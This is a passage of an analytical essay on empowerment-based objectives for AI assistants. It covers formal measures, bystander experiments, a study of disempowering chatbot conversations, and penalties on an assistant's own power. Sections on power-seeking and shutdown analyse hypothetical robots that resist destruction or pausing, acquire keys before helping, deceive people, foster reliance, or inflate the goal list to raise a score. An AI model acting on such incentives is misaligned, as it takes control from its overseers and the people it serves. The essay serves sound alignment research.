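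These figures count everything that happens over the three steps. If we count only the final state, the switches can be in 64 settings (6 bits) and the person can be in five places (2.32 bits), so the switches still score higher. Adding more switches widens the gap without limit. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors think the real world is often like this, because people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies.

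### What attainment guarantees

The same paper works out how empowerment relates to getting what one wants. It introduces goal revelation, which is the number of bits that an observer who watched everything would learn about which goal the person was pursuing. Four quantities then always come in the same order:

floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

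If a person usually attains whichever goal he pursues, and no outcome satisfies two goals, an observer can usually tell his goal from the outcome, so goal revelation can't be low. His goal affects the world only through his actions, so the outcome can't reveal more about his goal than it does about his actions. Empowerment is the most the outcome could reveal about his actions across all the ways he could behave, including the way he does behave, so what it reveals about his actual actions can't exceed his empowerment.

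In the master-key building, with one goal per room and the key in his hand, all four quantities are 3 bits. With the board of switches, the first three are 0 and empowerment is 9 bits. Good attainment therefore requires a minimum amount of empowerment, but no amount of empowerment is enough to guarantee any attainment.

Goal revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. Suppose there are two goals, and a device delivers the one a person wants 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way unrelated to his goal. An observer who sees the result learns 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone swaps the two controls and the person keeps using them as before, he gets the wrong result 90% of the time and never the right one. The observer still learns 0.9 bits, because mutual information measures how well the result predicts the goal, and the wrong result now predicts it as well as the right one did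 before.

Empowerment doesn't depend on labels either, so a person still has 3 bits if a robot always takes him to the room next to the one he asks for. This objection is limited, because he would probably learn within a few days to ask for the neighbouring room. A robot that matched requests to rooms at random every morning would leave him with 0 bits, like the faulty lift. Empowerment therefore overrates devices that are consistently wrong, but not unpredictable ones.

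To compare the quantities in environments with no deliberate trap, Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, linked by random probabilities, and he always chose the action most likely to produce his desired outcome. The order held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

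Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Many of the disagreements were small, since the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But every outcome in these environments was somebody's possible goal, and nobody had swapped any controls. These conditions favour agreement, and according to the paper, either useless options or swapped controls could remove it.

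The paper also proposes a check on assistants already in use, which uses their records to compare how often people get what they were after with how often they would have got it by chance. If people reach the room they want 90% of the time, when chance would bring them there one time in eight, the formula guarantees at least 2.25 bits of goal revelation. But results worse than chance also raise the score, so a robot that never takes anyone to the right room still scores 0.19 bits. The check also requires somebody to record what each person was trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors advise against training an assistant on the result, because rewarding a system for its score makes the score unreliable.

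### Bystanders

An assistant can also give one person options by taking them from another. Suppose Ann and Ben share the building, and Ben has the key. Only the person holding it can enter the locked rooms. A robot that maximizes Ann's empowerment would take the key from Ben and give it to her. Her empowerment would rise from 1 bit to 3 and his would fall from 3 to 1, but the robot's objective doesn't include his loss.

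*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* defines such an action as a local tradeoff. For each person, it adds up present and future empowerment, with later amounts discounted. An action is a local tradeoff if it raises the user's total and lowers the bystander's, compared with what a reference assistant would achieve on average. The paper proves that the bystander loses overall if

excess of local tradeoffs × smallest loss from each > largest possible gain from everything else

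where the excess is how much more often the assistant chooses such actions than the reference assistant does. This is close to bookkeeping, since it amounts to saying that the bystander loses when his losses exceed his gains. It does locate the cause in what the assistant chooses to do, and not just in the layout of the building.

The experiments used grids of 25 squares, in which a user and a bystander each walked to a goal that moved once they reached it. The assistant could move boxes that blocked their way. One version of the assistant maximized the user's empowerment over three steps, and another inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities and compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost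 empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives are large enough to rule out chance only in the last two rows. In the last row, the assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever he tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that it treated his movements as noise. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the empowerment assistant had less reason to stop him.

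Assistants that couldn't freeze anyone still got in the bystander's way. One pushed boxes towards his goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run.

The paper's definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that was as likely to help bystanders as to harm them would score about 50%. Four of the eight figures in the table are below that, and three are between 56% and 61%. The eighth, 96%, is much harder to explain as an even mix of help and harm.

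The choice of reference also affects what counts as a loss, as it does for attainable-utility penalties. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because freeing him never helped the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so the bystander lost out compared with that reference, but not compared with an assistant that did nothing.

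The researchers also tried a remedy, maximizing the sum of the two people's empowerment. They tested it in 110 layouts where each person had to fetch a key before entering a goal. In 106 of these, an assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander. Maximizing the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals, and the method requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do.

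A robot that maximizes the plain sum of people's empowerment can still sacrifice one person to benefit another. Suppose Ann and Ben can each enter the two open rooms, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. If the robot can give Ann all eight rooms by shutting Ben in one, it will do so, because Ann then has 3 bits and Ben has 0, which raises the sum from 2 bits to 3.

### Counting attainable goals

The main reply to these objections is a measure that counts the goals each person could attain and combines the results across people in a way that protects the weakest. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed it in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives a revised version from axioms. They call it individual power, but goal-attainment power is a clearer name here.

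A goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. His capability C(s, g) in state s for goal g is:

- 1 if the goal already holds in s
- 0 if everything is over and the goal doesn't hold
- γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the next states s′ otherwise

The average assumes that he pursues g in his usual way, mistakes included, while other people and the robot behave as the model predicts. Capability is therefore the probability that he attains the goal, discounted for delay. Goal-attainment power combines the capabilities for all the goals he might have:

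I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ above 1

If a person can be sure of attaining whichever of k goals he chooses, his capability for each goal is 1, ignoring the discount. These capabilities sum to k, so his power is log₂ k bits. In the master-key building, with one goal per room, his power equals his empowerment, which is 3 bits with the key and 1 bit without it.

The two measures differ when options are useless or unreliable. The board of switches adds nothing because the person's capability is 0 for all four goals, while working doors give him log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A robot that always takes him to the room next to the one he asks for also adds nothing as long as he keeps asking for the room he wants.

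The exponent ζ rewards reliability. A person who can choose either of two certain results has 1 bit of empowerment, and so does a person who can choose either of two coin tosses with four different results between them. With ζ at 2, the sum for the first person is 2, which gives 1 bit of goal-attainment power, and the sum for the second is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives 0 bits. For a person whose lift takes him to one of eight rooms at random, the sum is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, which gives −3 bits. *A Fair Objective* recommends 2 partly for neatness, because pure chance over a set of results then scores the negative of full control over them.

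The axioms determine the rest of the formula for I step by step.

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Labels don't matter, unreachable goals don't count, and a goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which state ranks higher | A sum over goals of some increasing function of C |
| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | The function curves upwards |
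| Delaying every goal equally never reverses the ranking of two states | The function is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power adds up across two unconnected situations | The logarithm |

The formula for capability has weaker support. Its axioms allow many versions, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

### Adding up people

The present power of a whole population, P, combines the power I of each person:

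P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I(s)), with ξ above 0

Several requirements lead to this form. The formula must treat people alike, ignore anyone whose power is the same in both states it compares, and give no weight to adding someone who is already all-powerful. Its ranking of states must not reverse when everyone's goals are delayed equally. The last requirement is either that transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, or that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to an equally powerful one.

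With ξ at 1, P is 0 when Ann and Ben have 1 bit each, because the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If Ann gets all eight rooms and Ben has only one, the sum is 1/8 + 1 and P falls to −0.17. P would stay below 0 however much power Ann gained, so her gains cannot make up for Ben's loss. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025 so that a robot would not take away one person's last choice between two things to benefit another.

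This protection weakens as the number of people grows. If Carol also has 1 bit, P for the three is −0.58. Giving Ann and Carol eight rooms each while confining Ben to one raises P to −0.32, so the robot would do it. ξ must be at least log₂(k + 1) to protect one person's last bit against any gain to k others who have 1 bit each. For a city of a million people, this minimum is about 20, and P then depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

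*A Fair Objective* then combines P over time and over uncertain futures. The axioms for those steps allow formulas that either favour or oppose inequality between periods, and the designers chose to oppose it.

### Allowing for mistakes

Because capability depends on how people behave, a robot that maximizes it has a reason to guard against their mistakes. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, with a discount rate of 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, his capability for each goal is 0.89. If it asks him to confirm, and starts again when the two answers differ, his capability rises to 0.964. A second confirmation would lower it to 0.958, because the added delay outweighs the gain in accuracy. A robot that maximizes empowerment has no reason to ask, because channel capacity is calculated as if the person can always give the right order.

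The same feature can make a robot withhold options. *A Fair Objective* considers a person who sometimes picks the wrong item from a menu. He is e^β times as likely to pick the item he wants as any other given item, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. When ζ = 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1.

In the master-key building, with β at 2, he gets the room he wants 51% of the time when he can choose among eight rooms and 60% of the time when he can choose among six. His power is 1.08 bits with eight rooms and 1.09 with six, so the robot would slightly prefer to keep two doors locked. If the robot estimated β at 1, it would calculate that two rooms were best and keep the other six locked. An error in its estimate of how easily he gets confused could therefore keep him locked out of three quarters of the building.

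Heitzig and Potham reduce this risk by having the robot maximize only softly, so it chooses better actions more often but not always. This limits the damage from a poor model but does not improve the model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise say that their bounds hold for the person as the robot models him, and for the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

Rewarding a robot for goal-attainment power can also encourage it to deceive people. *A Fair Objective* notes that a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make them cooperate less and so attain fewer of their goals. It suggests adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot's model predicts.

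### Who writes the list of goals

The measure also depends on which goals the designer lists. Suppose the list has one goal for each of seven rooms and 100 goals, such as reading a particular book, for the eighth, which is open to everyone. A person can then attain 101 goals without the key and 107 with it. The key is worth 0.08 bits instead of 2, so a robot would have little reason to hand it over.

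*A Fair Objective* acknowledges that some goals come in many more variants than others, and that a list of goals can be manipulated. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors warn that a machine maximizing the measure could manipulate the choice of list. Here, it could keep adding variants of goals that are already attainable and report a rise in human power without enabling people to do anything new.

One proposed fix is to make every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to choose the list. But then each setting of the useless switches is also a goal. Over three steps and without discounting, the board gives the person 64 attainable goals (6 bits) and working doors give him five (2.32 bits), so the robot would choose the switches again.

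The robot could also weight the goals by how likely people are to have them and update the weights as it learns. The switches would then count for little, but the robot would again have to guess what people want, which the approach was meant to avoid. In *AvE*, assistants that guessed a person's goal wrongly sometimes left that person stuck.

### People who hand over the choice

Both measures depend on what a person could do if he tried. Suppose he asks the robot each morning which room he ought to want, and always goes there. He still has 3 bits on either measure, because he could have asked for any room. The effective empowerment of Myers and colleagues would fall to 0 if the robot's advice counts as part of his situation, because the advice then predicts everything he does. But it would fall just as far if he were right to take the advice.

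Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of loss in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgements are not his own, or his actions don't fit his values. For example, someone short of time might have a chatbot write his public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and send it even though it doesn't express his view. He has lost no options, because he could have written his own comment, but he is still disempowered under this definition.

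A single conversation seldom reveals a person's values. The researchers therefore had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate each conversation's potential to disempower on a scale from none to severe. In conversations rated moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting having sent a message the chatbot wrote. The rates of severe ratings below come from the summary of the study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

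| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Mild potential was far more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Sharma and his co-authors estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

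In the worst cases, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or governments were persecuting them, or wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Users mostly asked for this, wanting to know what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and seldom disputed the answer.

These figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who regretted the advice later without returning to say so. They also had no comparison with what the same people would have believed or done without a chatbot. The study therefore measures how often people hand over their judgement in worrying ways, but it doesn't measure how much control they lose by doing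 so.

Users' ratings make the problem harder to correct. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or moral judgements and there were signs of harm, but it stayed high when they had come to believe something false. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why.

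Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that learns to predict which responses people will like. Sharma and his co-authors wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. They then rated the replies with a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The top-rated replies were about as likely to be disempowering as replies chosen at random.

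## Whether an assistant that empowers people still gathers power

An assistant rewarded only for a person's options gets no reward for having options of its own. But it may need a key, money or electricity to widen the person's options, and then it has a reason to acquire those resources and to stay switched on.

### An argument for empowerment in place of values

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in 2022 that a machine could serve people without learning what they value. He reasoned that agents with very different long-term goals would start with much the same plan of gaining health, knowledge, money and allies, so increasing a person's empowerment would serve almost any goal the person has or might adopt later. He also assumed that a capable AI will need a workable approximation of empowerment for its own planning and will learn to model people as well as itself.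 A designer could then make a selfish machine altruistic by having it score people's future options instead of its own.

One reader replied that all three premises could be true and this conclusion still false. The first premise also has to be stronger than the versions of instrumental convergence that Tarsney and Gallow defend. It requires that maximizing a person's options produce nearly the same plan as maximizing what the person wants, not just that agents with random goals often prefer more options. Cannell conceded that the two plans nearly match only over long horizons and suggested that the machine learn people's short-term preferences separately. The machine would then still need a model of values, though a smaller one.

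*My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* questions whether empowerment describes what people want. Someone deliberately seeking empowerment would do many things that people do, such as staying healthy, making friends and saving money. But according to the essay, people have a collection of separate drives, such as a fear of heights, that only approximate a drive for empowerment, and approximations tend to fail in new environments. Empowerment also doesn't explain why people want sex or children. Cannell replied that infants do learn from a general drive for control, and come to care about status because so much depends on what their parents think. He agreed that sex is an exception, and allowed that a machine devoted to a few particular people might try to end reproduction.

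### Power first, help later

Cannell acknowledged that a machine built to empower people would first empower itself. The master key example shows why. Suppose the person can't get the key himself, and the robot can either permanently unlock one door today or spend some days getting the key and then open any door he asks for. One unlocked door gives him three rooms, or 1.58 bits a day. While the robot is getting the key, he has only 1 bit a day, but afterwards he has 3. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a robot that maximizes his total empowerment will choose the key if it can get it within 122 days. With a factor of 0.999, the limit rises to 1,228 days.

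An observer would have trouble telling this robot from one that wanted the key for itself. Cannell likewise concluded that selfish and altruistic machines would at first behave alike, and called this probably bad news. He hoped researchers could tell them apart by examining a machine's internals, or by testing it in a simulated world where selfish and altruistic plans would diverge sooner.

The objective in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* makes waiting less attractive because it gives extra weight to periods when people have little power. It has two inequality parameters, one for differences between people and one for differences between periods. Setting both to 1 reduces the longest worthwhile wait from 122 days to 80.

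### People who want to spend their power

Another reader objected that a machine whose only goal is a person's power would oppose the person using it, since using power often means giving some up. If the person in the master-key building wanted to trade the key for a painting, he would go from 3 bits a day to 1, and the robot would lose 200 bits of reward over time. The robot would have a reason to talk him out of the trade, or to make him want power for its own sake.

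Cannell replied that a machine has no reason to change people's long-term goals if its aim is to help them achieve whatever goals they have. It might try to make them more patient, or use clever words to steer them towards choices that leave them better placed later. Cannell expected this influence to be limited, partly because empowering a person would be meaningless unless the machine preserved that person's identity.

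A third reader asked about timing. A machine might spend Monday gathering resources and give them to a person on Tuesday, to keep for the rest of his life. Or it might spend Monday brainwashing him to want more power, so that from Tuesday on he gathers more himself. Most people would welcome the first and be horrified by the second, but both could raise his later empowerment by the same amount, so the formula itself doesn't favour the first. Cannell answered that a machine more capable than people would find it easier to create the wealth itself, but that could be false when people are easy to persuade.

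People also sometimes want to limit their own options. One critic cited a tourist who goes down in a submarine and a protester who has himself tied to a tree, as well as the copilot in *Lunar Lander* that hovered instead of landing when its empowerment bonus was too large. Cannell blamed the game's short horizon, since a craft with limited fuel and a long mission ahead would have more options after landing. The critic answered that choosing the horizon is difficult, because a machine hovers if its horizon is too short and never lets anyone spend money if it is too long.

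Cannell expected that such a machine would also aim to give people power over itself, and might eventually hand over all its computing resources. He thought that if human empowerment is the right objective, the machine doesn't also need to be corrigible. But the people who disagree with it about the painting would have to overrule it, and the objective gives it no reason to let them.

### What Heitzig and Potham expect

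Heitzig and Potham make more specific predictions about a robot that maximizes their measure of goal-attainment power, which depends on how many goals people could attain and how reliably. They proved some for small models and only argued for others.

| Prediction | Support |
|---|---|
| The robot makes binding promises about its behaviour | Proof for one perfectly rational person |
| It lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it | Calculation for one person and two buttons, true for most settings |
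| It usually divides resources evenly | Informal argument |
| It follows social norms that help people attain their goals | Informal argument |
| It may gain more power than the people it helps | Informal argument |

The proof about promises assumes that the person thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out. If the robot promises to do what it would have done anyway, he can plan around it. In the master-key building, if the robot promises to open whichever door he names, he knows that asking will work. This makes the robot predictable without making it less powerful. In their earlier version, Heitzig and Potham encouraged promises by having the robot assume that people prepare for the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic.

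They reason that splitting resources equally is best unless each additional unit adds more to a person's power than the one before. Their example of unintended power-seeking is a robot that does research and tells people its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. They call it debatable whether this is a problem if people also gain power.

The button calculation bears most directly on the robot's own power. One button pauses the robot and the other destroys it, and the robot can disable either. Each working button adds one bit to the person's power, because pausing or destroying the robot counts among his possible goals. But he loses the robot's help while it is paused, and loses it for good if he destroys it. The robot therefore tends to disable the destroy button but to leave the pause button working, unless it expects him to pause it often or its help is worth a lot.

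The paper finds that a robot whose help is worth 10 bits tolerates a pause button if it expects the person to pause it in less than about one step in 11. That limit appears far too high, because the proof raises the person's bits of power to an exponent, whereas the objective defined earlier in the paper raises 2 to the number of bits. Using that objective, with both inequality parameters set to 1, the limit is about one step in 1,000.

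We can apply this objective to the master key, counting only the rooms the person can enter that day. Each day adds 2^(−bits) to a discounted total that the robot tries to keep low. Suppose the robot keeps the key and opens doors on request, so the person has 3 bits while it is on and 1 bit while it is paused. Without a pause button, each day adds 1/8. A working button gives him an extra bit, so a day adds 1/16 if the robot is on and 1/4 if it is paused. If p is the chance that he pauses it on a given day, the robot leaves the button working when

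(1 − 0.99p)/16 + 0.99p/4 < 1/8

which is true for p below about 34%. The table compares this robot with one that has given him the key.

| | The robot keeps the key | The person has the key |
|---|---|---|
| His power while the robot is on | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| His power while the robot is off | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| The robot disables the pause button if the daily chance that he uses it is above | 34% | never |
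| The robot disables the destroy button if the daily chance that he uses it is above | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 200 |

(The 1 in 1,400 assumes that he never pauses the robot.)

A robot that keeps the key makes itself harder to do without, which gives it more reason to resist being turned off. Even a robot that gave no useful help would protect itself a little, because a person who destroyed it could no longer choose whether to pause it, and the measure counts that as a loss of the person's power.

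Heitzig and Potham also tested their objective in a small grid world, where a locked door blocked a person's way and the robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside. The robot had no other use for the key, and nobody could switch the robot off, so the test shows that it learned to help but not whether it would give up power.

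They accept that their robot would protect its own existence and might sometimes refuse to let people pause it. They are unsure whether this is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases human power as the robot measures it. That defence depends on the robot's model of people and its list of their goals, both of which could be wrong.

### Keeping the key or handing it over

A penalty on the robot's own power might prevent some of this. Suppose again that the key hangs where only the robot can reach it. The person has 3 bits of empowerment whether the robot opens doors on request or hands him the key, so human empowerment alone gives the robot no reason to prefer either.

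To calculate the penalties, we use one auxiliary reward for each room, which the robot collects by being there itself. We assume that the robot needs the key to enter the six locked rooms, that it can fetch the key and hand it to the person in one action, and that the person never lets the robot in. As before, the baseline is doing nothing for one day, which leaves the key on its hook.

| What the robot does | Person's empowerment | Absolute change | Decrease-only | Gain-only |
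|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the key on its hook | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps it and opens doors on request | 3 bits | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Hands it over for good | 3 bits | 594 | 594 | 0 |
| Hands it over and can borrow it from tomorrow | 3 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute-change and decrease-only penalties both favour keeping the key, because giving it away would keep the robot out of six rooms it could otherwise enter tomorrow. Only the gain-only penalty favours handing it over permanently. The symmetry that made the original penalty attractive for shutdown therefore discourages a robot from giving power to people.

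The result changes if the person lends the key back. If the robot can borrow it from the next day on, it loses nothing by handing the key over instead of leaving it on the hook, and the absolute-change penalty now favours handing it over. With a two-day wait, the penalty for handing it over is 5.94, just below the 6 for keeping it, but with a three-day wait it is 11.8. The robot has to be about 99% confident that the person will lend the key back the next day before handing it over carries the smaller penalty.

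The gain-only result is also fragile. Suppose the robot has to take the key one day and can hand it over only the next. It incurs a penalty of 6 for taking the key, and the total stays at 6 whether or not it hands the key over. A designer who wanted the robot to pass power on would have to reward it for doing so, or make the penalty recur for as long as it held the key.

*A Fair Objective* suggests having the robot assume that it might break down at any step, which also breaks the tie. If the robot hands over the key, the person has 3 bits a day whatever happens to the robot, or 300 in total. If it keeps the key and has a 1% chance of breaking down each day, after which the person has only the two open rooms, his expected total is about 200. With a weight of β on human empowerment and λ on the absolute-change penalty, this difference makes the robot hand over the key when β is above 5.9λ.

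### When the person depends on the machine

An objective can reward human empowerment and penalize the robot's power without contradiction, because the two terms concern different agents. With the gain-only penalty, the robot can earn the full reward and incur no penalty by handing over the key in one action. The terms conflict only if the person needs the robot to have power. Suppose the locks are so stiff that only the robot can turn the key. Handing it over would then leave the person with 1 bit of empowerment, and the robot must keep the key to give him 3. With the robot's help, he gains 200 bits over time and the penalty is 6λ, so the robot helps him only if β is above 0.03λ.

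The conflict is larger in the building with the off-switch, where taking the key also keeps the robot on and incurs a penalty of 800λ. With stiff locks, the person has 3 bits of empowerment a day if the robot stays on and 1 bit if it doesn't, so the robot resists shutdown when β is above 4λ. The threshold was 2.7λ when the drive rewarded the robot's own empowerment, so rewarding the person's empowerment makes resistance less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the person already had a key he could use, the robot would add nothing to his options and would have no reason to stay on.

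A robot can also create this dependence without holding anything. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers a machine that can only give advice. The model tracks ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and lets the machine's own messages change it:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

η measures how strongly a message encourages reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0, a person who starts out ignoring the machine follows its advice more than half the time after seven messages.

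Oberman measures a person's power by what that person could guarantee himself even if the machine gave the worst possible advice. Oberman proves that, for any goal, this never rises as ε increases. The proof assumes that the machine can recommend anything the person could have done alone, and that a person who doesn't follow the advice acts as if he hadn't heard it. In the master-key building, someone who holds the key can guarantee himself 100 days' worth of reward in his favourite room if he ignores the robot. If he follows its advice on half of all days, he can guarantee only 50. His empowerment is still 3 bits, because he could have gone anywhere.

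Encouraging reliance can benefit the machine as acquiring resources would. In Oberman's worked example, a machine rewarded for the person's approval never encourages reliance if a session lasts 15 rounds, but does if it lasts 16. Resetting the machine's influence often enough removes the incentive. A limit on ε also bounds how much of his guarantee the person can lose, though neither measure recovers what he has already lost to bad advice. These results are for machines rewarded for approval, and Oberman doesn't prove them for a human-empowerment objective. But channel capacity doesn't fall when people come to rely on advice, so rewarding it gives a machine no reason to avoid encouraging reliance.

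### Counting other people's abilities

The attainable-utility penalty covers only the agent's own abilities, so it misses power that the agent moves from one person to another. If a robot takes the key from Ben and gives it to Ann, the penalty is 0 as long as the robot could get the key back from Ann as easily as from Ben.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead calculate the extra term from other agents' prospects. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives

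α × average over V of min( V(s′), V(s₀) )

where each V gives the reward that another agent can expect from a given state, s₀ is the starting state and α is a weight they call the caring coefficient. The minimum makes this a decrease-only version. They also define versions that reward improvements or count only the worst-off agent.

One of their experiments closely resembles the master key. Two agents each had to collect materials, enter a factory and make a box, and the factory had only one key. The second agent followed fixed rules. The first received its own reward plus α times the second agent's reward, with no minimum.

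| Caring coefficient α | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with it |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Uses it, then returns it |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent use it first |

The first agent lost 1 point by returning the key and saved the second agent 90, so a weight slightly above 1/90 on the second agent's points was enough for the first to return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent gave up 8 points so that the second could gain 8, which left their total unchanged.

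The decrease-only version, applied to Ben with one reward per room, would give a loss of 600, because six rooms worth 100 each are no longer open to him. Ann's empowerment rises by 200 bits over time. The robot would therefore leave the key with Ben if the weight on his loss were more than a third of the weight on her empowerment. *A Fair Objective* mentions a stricter alternative in which the robot may help whoever it works for only in ways that don't reduce people's combined long-term power.

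Neither approach limits the robot's own power. If the robot takes the key from its hook and opens doors for everyone, nobody is worse off, so it incurs no penalty, however much people come to depend on it. A designer worried about both problems would need two separately weighted penalties, one only for the robot's gains and one only for bystanders' losses.

The method in *Be Considerate* may give the agent a reason never to finish, because the agent receives the extra term only when it finishes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward, the agent doesn't discount later rewards, and it always has a way to finish. The starting-state baseline also gives the agent a reason to interfere, as it did in the sushi restaurant.

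The designer also has to know how much reward other agents can expect from each state, on comparable scales. If the robot recorded Ben's rewards on a scale ten times smaller, his loss would count as 60 instead of 600. The weight needed to protect him would then rise from a third of the weight on Ann's empowerment to more than three times as much as that weight.
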